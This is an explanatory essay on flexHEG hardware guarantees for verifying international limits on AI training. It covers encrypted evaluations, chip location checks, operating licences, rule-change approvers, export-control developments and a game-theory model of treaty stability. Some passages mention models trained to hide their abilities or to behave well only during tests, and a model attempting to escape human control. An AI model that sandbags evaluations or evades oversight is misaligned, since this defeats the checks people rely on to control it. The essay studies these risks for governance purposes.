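The counting scheme may be enough for a simple FLOP limit. Verifying claims about how a developer trained a model requires an audit, a compute graph or a restricted framework, because a well-informed state could fool scanning too easily.

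### Private tests, controlled models and location

Records of training give only a rough idea of what a model can do, so an agreement might refer to test results instead. A flexHEG device could take an encrypted model from the developer and an encrypted test from the evaluator, run the test and release only the score. The device's signature would tie the score to that model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential evaluations with Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined on existing hardware. Testing needs far fewer chips than training, and Aarne and Petrie suggest that states could use flexHEG devices only for testing if the devices were scarce.

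Encryption can also limit where a model can be used. A device could release a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, only in a form that approved devices can decrypt, and those devices could run the model only with certain safeguards switched on. A leading state could then give a rival lasting, private use of a model that the rival could not copy or alter, but a single successful break-in would permanently defeat this arrangement.

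To check a chip's location, a trusted server at a known location sends it a message and times the signed reply. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. This method can usually identify only the country a chip is in. It also relies on the chip's key staying secret, because anyone who extracted the key could answer from somewhere else.

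### Turning a check into a restriction

If a guarantee processor can check a claim on the device, it can usually enforce that claim too. To enforce a FLOP limit, for example, it would block any operation that would take a training run's total past the threshold. Petrie and colleagues call this kind of restriction a rule. Rules would normally be the same for every device, and owners could not switch them off.

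With a binding commitment, the owner chooses a rule and locks the chip into it for a fixed period. Two states could each lock their chips this way, verify the other's lock and promise to renew well before it expired. If one failed to renew on time, the other would have some warning before the restriction ended.

An operating licence is a signed, time-limited permission for a chip to do some or all kinds of work. It is more reliable than a stop signal because the owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the signal. If the owner blocks a new licence, the chip stops when the old one runs out, and the owner cannot forge the signature on a replacement. Each licence can also specify the oldest acceptable version of the rules, which forces owners to install updates.

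With three-month licences, a chip could keep running for up to three months after the authority decided to stop it. Shorter licences would shorten this delay but be more of a burden, though a one-way data link could deliver them without letting any information out.

Whoever issues licences has great power over chip owners. A baseline ruleset limits this power by always permitting some work, such as jobs on small clusters or running approved models with specified safeguards. If the approved list covered most popular models, many chips that only run models for users would never need a licence. But the baseline protects owners only if nobody can revoke it, so nobody could fix a flaw in it without the owners' cooperation. A permanently approved model might also turn out to be dangerous.

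### What the chip cannot detect

A chip cannot detect a user's intent. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching a computer system for weaknesses, which can involve the same computation whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Location limits and licences can keep chips away from people already under suspicion, but those people have to be identified by other means.

Safety is also hard to define precisely, so Aarne and Petrie propose measurable substitutes, such as requiring developers to use a minimum amount of computation to supervise each deployed model. A chip could confirm that developers used that much computation, but not that the supervision worked.

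Evaluations come closer to what states care about, but a developer can train a model to hide its abilities or to behave well only during tests. Keeping the tests secret helps, but Petrie and colleagues still call designing tests that withstand such training a very difficult open problem. Checking whether a developer has trained a model this way, without exposing private training data, is also very difficult.

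A developer could also train several models separately, each below the limit, and use them as parts of a larger system, and the chips would have no straightforward way of detecting the connection. Petrie and colleagues expect such systems to perform worse than a single large model and suggest lowering thresholds to compensate. For models that leave the flexHEG system, they guess that further training and merging would add no more capability than a tenfold increase in computation. If so, a limit meant to hold capabilities to the level of 10^26 FLOP would have to be set at 10^25 FLOP.

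### Do training limits still make sense?

Limits on training FLOP best suit pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers now also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. The counting scheme should handle this reasonably well, because attempts generated on flexHEG devices come with receipts. Petrie and Aarne mention that failed attempts that never leave the chip might not be counted. This gap should usually be small, since the chip's next message would include all its earlier work in the count. Automatic scanning would have more trouble, because a chip generating attempts for training looks much like one answering customers.

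Inference, or running a finished model, is a bigger problem. A training limit does not restrict how long a model can work on a problem or how many copies can work together. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne pointed to OpenAI's o1 and o3, which achieved strong results by computing more before answering, and said it was unclear how important guarantees beyond pre-training would be. Now that AI agents can work for hours, such guarantees look essential. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that an agreement can set its threshold in FLOP per second instead of total FLOP. That would cover inference, but also harmless services with many users.

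Baker and colleagues add that any fixed limit becomes easier to get around as chips and algorithms improve. They expect verification to give states time to understand and prepare for new capabilities, but not to prevent those capabilities indefinitely. Ammann and Dalrymple themselves call training computation an important but imperfect proxy for capability. A FLOP limit is therefore more useful as a trigger for tests and reporting than as the only measure of danger.

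### Verification with less new hardware

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. They group flexHEG with the network taps and are wary of relying on security built into AI chips, partly because a flaw could mean replacing the chips. Replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

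In one of their alternatives, developers declare their work and a separate, trusted cluster repeats random parts of it, while power meters help reveal whether the chips did anything else. Repeating only a sample takes less computation. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of catching a developer who misreported one record in 1,000, however many records there were. Accelerators can give slightly different answers when they repeat a calculation, which complicates the comparison. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that tolerates small numerical differences and runs on standard infrastructure. However, its checks run inside confidential computing hardware, so they inherit weaknesses like the one that TEE.fail exposed.

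Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need to trust hardware. They prove mathematically that someone carried out a computation correctly, without revealing its private inputs. They are quick to check but very slow to produce. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, report that proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a GPU would need nearly three years to prove a day's work. Inference is getting faster to prove. Xia and colleagues list a company's figure of 53 tokens (word fragments) a second for a 31-billion-parameter model on one H100. Even if proofs took no time to produce, they would cover only the declared computation, so the verifier would still need compute accounting to rule out a second, undeclared one.

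Network taps, repeated calculations and mathematical proofs can supply evidence, but they don't stop a chip from running forbidden work, so states that want enforcement would still need something like flexHEG. For verification alone, the alternatives may be ready sooner, though Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical ones until they are researched and tested much more. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were.

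## From export controls to an international agreement

Petrie and colleagues sketch a future in which companies and governments develop early versions of the chips for their own reasons, and rival powers adopt the technology jointly only after something has alarmed them. They do not expect states to sign a treaty before the chips are developed.

AI companies already want to protect their models from theft, and the United States wants to know where exported chips end up. "Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees" describes how these two demands could lead to a rough early system that combines confidential computing with a custom network card, which would act as the guarantee processor for a whole server. Locks, seals and cameras would provide much of the physical security. Governments could then require the system for certain exports and, in return, let companies sell to countries that now seem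 too risky.

An AI-assisted attack, a model with superhuman hacking ability, or a model's serious attempt to escape human control might alarm major governments. They would then want limits on AI development and proof that their rivals were complying. They would extend the systems already running in exported data centres to other facilities, starting with those of the leading AI companies. Experts from each side would review the designs and take sample components apart, while an international body oversaw the factories and registered powerful chips.

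### What has happened to the export rules

The first stage relied on one American regulation, the AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which sorted countries into tiers. From 2026, approved operators in the middle tier would have needed extensive security to host the most sensitive models. In May 2025, two days before most of the framework's requirements were due to take effect, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the framework. The flexHEG reports appeared online the following month.

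Since then, American policy has both loosened and tightened. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States, according to a timeline in ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). In November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the rules for overseas data centres, which now need a licence to supply more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*.

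The Chip Security Act, still a bill on 4 December 2026, is the closest proposal in Congress to the location checks that Petrie and colleagues wanted in export policy. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had just given the last approval needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Act would require the Commerce Department to write rules for tracking advanced AI chips after export, by checking either their location or their owners' inventories. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), the draft allows for facility inspections, company statements or location signals from the chips. Inspections and company statements need no new technology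 on the chip, so the Act could become law without bringing flexHEG much closer.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm his account.

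On 30 November 2026, Nvidia took a voluntary step towards tracking its chips by announcing that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, firms that rent out GPUs, to use its monitoring software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software estimates a chip's location from server data and signal delays and covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026). Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

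China has already objected to the idea of monitored chips. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with American export limits. The regulator's announcement cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features but included no technical findings. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that building backdoors or a remote "kill switch" into chips would be a gift to hackers.

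These events support only part of the paper's forecast. Export controls are creating demand for location checks, but they are also keeping the best American chips out of China. A companion to the Chip Security Act would ban the sale of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips there for at least 18 months. The monitored chips will therefore be mostly in other countries, although a treaty would need them most in Chinese data centres. And a tool that an American company runs for American audits gives Beijing no reason to trust a later version used to verify a treaty.

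### Two kinds of agreement

If the major powers decided to cooperate, Aarne and Petrie see two main ways to use the chips. In the first, a verification-based agreement, participants would fit flexHEG to a large share of their data-centre accelerators and use it to prove that they were keeping agreed limits. If a state broke the limits or stopped supplying proof, the others would retaliate, most likely by abandoning the limits too. They could also impose sanctions or stop selling it chips.

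In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips would enforce the limits. No state could rewrite the rules alone, so a state that wanted to leave would have to return gradually to making unrestricted chips, which would give the others time to react. The rules would also bind smugglers and terrorists, who may not care about sanctions. But the rules could cover only what a chip can detect. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest a mixture, in which chips block the most dangerous kinds of training and states share verified test results for other powerful models.

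### Who can change the rules

Whoever can change the rules in a ruleset-based agreement has power over everyone's chips. Aarne and Petrie propose a small group of approvers, each a major state or bloc. The manufacturer would load their public keys into every guarantee processor, which would accept a rule change only if every approver had signed it. Each version of the rules would expire after a set period, such as three months, and a chip without a valid version would lock or fall back to a restrictive baseline. If the approvers could not agree on a new version, a majority could extend the current one.

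Requiring every approver's signature prevents a coalition from writing rules against one approver, for example by slowing down a type of chip that only that state uses. It also gives each approver a veto over new restrictions, so they can be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept. Adding approvers makes abuse harder but decisions slower. Voting could remove the veto, but major powers would probably demand enough votes to restore it. If a change needed seven votes out of ten, a major power would want at least four, enough to block the change alone. Smaller states could share one approver's place.

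Expiry dates stop owners from staying on old, looser rules and force them to install security fixes. However, if states fail to agree on new rules before the old ones expire, every chip in the scheme could shut down. A state that had secretly disabled the controls on its own chips could refuse to sign the new rules and leave its rivals' data centres idle.

If a majority of approvers can extend the rules, no single approver can block an extension to force concessions from the others. With three approvers, two could still refuse to extend the rules until the third gave in to their demands. Their own chips would stop too, so the threat would be most believable from states with many unprotected chips.

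Letting any one approver extend the rules would prevent such blackmail but make cheating easier. Suppose all three approvers sign stricter rules, and one then secretly extends the old rules for the chips in a hidden data centre. Those chips could not detect that the new rules exist. Inspectors could ask for every chip to attest to its version of the rules, but the cheating state could report the hidden chips lost. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that will not sign two conflicting versions. They leave the details to further research.

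They also consider a ratchet under which rules can only become looser. States might choose this after a frightening incident, starting with a ban on nearly all large computations and adding exceptions as they learned which were safe. Chip owners would not have to fear harsher rules later, but nobody could force them to install a fix if the original rules had a loophole.

### Registries, missing chips and chips outside the scheme

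A registry would make inspections possible and let states trace a violation to someone they can punish. Aarne and Petrie propose registering chips, data centres, chip factories and some chip-making equipment, and inspecting each at random. Devices could also log every period without power, which their owners would have to explain. Owners would send failed devices to a trusted facility for destruction.

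A government could still falsely claim that chips had gone missing and move them to a secret data centre. The claim would be plausible only if some chips really do disappear, and Huang's testimony suggests that they do. If a state had a million registered chips and could plausibly lose 1% of them (an invented figure), the 10,000 missing chips could perform about 10^25 FLOP in a month, assuming each ran at 40% of a full speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. Losses would have to be far smaller for other states to ignore them.

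If the chips needed operating licences, the authorities could refuse to renew the licences of missing chips. This might restore confidence after a genuine loss. It would also add some enforcement to an agreement otherwise based on verification.

Millions of accelerators without flexHEG would still be in use when an agreement began. Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on manufacturers' records, followed by inspections and, for some chips, retrofitting. They expect good coverage because a fairly small number of multinational companies own most of these chips and keep them in large data centres. But a census could not rule out a secret government data centre, particularly if the government could make companies falsify their records. Aarne and Petrie would probably exempt gaming GPUs because they think these are too few and too awkward to gather into large clusters unnoticed.

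The parties would also have to define an AI chip. Aarne and Petrie find American export controls somewhat encouraging on this point. After the United States revised its definition in October 2023, widespread smuggling replaced legal workarounds, which suggests that the new definition covered the right chips.

No signature system can stop a state with its own chip industry from making accelerators without flexHEG. The parties would have to keep renegotiating which chips needed protection and monitor each other's factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading the supply chain so that no bloc can make advanced chips alone. They noted in April 2025 that no country had a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips. Export controls work against this, because a country that cannot buy chips has a strong reason to make all of its own.

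### Would states keep to it?

Aarne and Petrie cite Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* for the criticism that any such agreement would be unstable, because each side would be too tempted to break it and win the AI race. They respond with a simple model of two states, which uses four quantities:

- **U(C)** is the value to a state of both sides keeping the agreement, set at 1.
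- **U(W)** is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe.
- **P(doom)** is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe for both, such as a great-power war or loss of control over AI.
- **P(W|D)** is the probability that a state wins the race if it is the first to defect, assuming there is no catastrophe.

Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe both count as 0. The expected value of defecting is then the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and the chance of winning. A state does better by cooperating if

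U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

The paper's main example sets U(W) at 1.5 and P(doom) at 0.1. Since 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35, cooperation holds if the first defector's chance of winning is below 1/1.35, or about 0.74. The paper bases the 10% risk partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate for an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. It argues that the risk would be higher without international coordination, and that smaller catastrophes count too.

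The table gives the same threshold for other values.

| Value of winning, U(W) | Risk of catastrophe, P(doom) | Cooperation holds if the first defector's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 33% | 75% |
| 4 | 10% | 28% |

With U(W) at 1.5, a state would cooperate even if it saw no danger in racing, unless its chance of winning was above two-thirds. The encouraging result therefore comes mainly from assuming that states don't value victory much more than the status quo. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that the model is sensitive to U(W), and that a state might put it between 2 and 10 if it valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size. At a 10% risk of catastrophe, a state that put U(W) above about 2.2 would prefer racing to the agreement even with only a 50% chance of winning.

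The appendix also contains an error. Aarne and Petrie write that if P(doom) exceeds 1/U(W), cooperation is stable regardless of the chance of winning, but setting P(W|D) to 1 in their inequality gives a threshold of 1 − 1/U(W). When U(W) is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33%, while the printed formula gives 67%. When U(W) is 4, the correct threshold is 75% and the printed formula gives 25%, which would make a very unstable agreement look stable. The 0.74 figure does not depend on this formula.

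The model also treats losing to a rival as no better than destruction, which the paper acknowledges is unrealistic. If losing is worth 0.3, the threshold in the main example falls from 0.74 to about 0.68.

A state that is well ahead is harder to persuade. With an 80% chance of winning and U(W) at 1.5, it would expect 1.08 from racing at a 10% risk of catastrophe, slightly more than the 1 it gets from cooperating. It would cooperate only if it put the risk above about 17%. The weaker state, with a 20% chance of winning, would expect 0.27 from racing, so it could make concessions and still gain from an agreement. Concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.08 to the leader would be enough to persuade it.

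A lagging state would probably prefer a guarantee that preserves the balance of power, such as caps on computing power, shared access to the best models or a veto over large training runs. Aarne and Petrie expect a leading state to prefer a narrower promise not to threaten others' security, for instance by developing technology that would defeat their nuclear deterrents. Verifying that promise could eventually mean monitoring a country's entire research system. The lagging state has reason to press for the stronger guarantee early, while it still has the military and economic power to bargain with.

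### Why verification alone may be more stable

Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification would probably be more stable than one based on enforcement, even though enforcement makes defection difficult. This assumes that the agreement really deals with the risks that led states to sign it. If one state cheats and the others find out, they can immediately start using their own unrestricted chips. The cheating state then gains only a small lead, which keeps P(W|D) fairly close to 0.5.

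Under a ruleset, a state might spend years secretly looking for a way around the restrictions. If it found a software flaw that freed many chips at once, its rivals would still be bound by the rules, and it could refuse to sign any change that would release them. The authors think even the possibility of such a one-sided escape could make a ruleset unacceptable to major states.

If an agreement based on verification collapsed, every party would have large numbers of chips ready for the forbidden work, and the race could be sudden and reckless. In the model, this higher risk of catastrophe gives states another reason not to defect, but it also makes a collapse worse. A ruleset would be better than verification if a few hours of cheating could bring decisive victory before anyone could respond. In April 2025, the authors did not find that particularly plausible.

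The argument depends on fast detection and a clear response. In the model, states can only cooperate or defect, while real governments would have to judge whether a refused inspection or a batch of lost chips was defection. If they discovered one secret data centre, they would wonder how many others there were. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating could accept more intrusive inspections for a while to rebuild trust.

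### Sovereignty, surveillance and control over computing

Under a ruleset, a country's data centres would depend on regular signatures from foreign governments. China's reaction to the H20 suggests how it might view that arrangement. Aarne and Petrie's proposal could give major powers a veto and a part in designing the chips, but states that aren't approvers would have much less protection. A verification-based agreement avoids most of this problem because no foreign government can switch anything off.

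Surveillance is a concern under either kind of agreement. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* argues that owners would always know what they were proving and could refuse an illegal demand, and that enforcement features belong only on specialised AI chips, never in personal devices. It adds that determined governments can already watch their citizens by other means. This is true, but a ready-made system for proving what a chip has done would still make it easier for governments to demand more proof.

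Rules about computing could also be used to suppress competitors or political opponents. Aarne and Petrie would limit the agreement explicitly to international security and write protections into national law, perhaps even into constitutions. They argue that states will accept flexHEG only if they come to believe AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons. In that case, they argue, states will impose some kind of control anyway, and flexHEG could make that control more private and more multilateral. But governments that are this afraid of AI might also be quick to set the legal protections aside.

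One proposed safeguard for operating licences is to design the hardware so that a chip runs with a licence from any one of several major states. All of those states would then have to agree before anyone could shut the chip down. But this would also let a single friendly government keep a violator's chips running.
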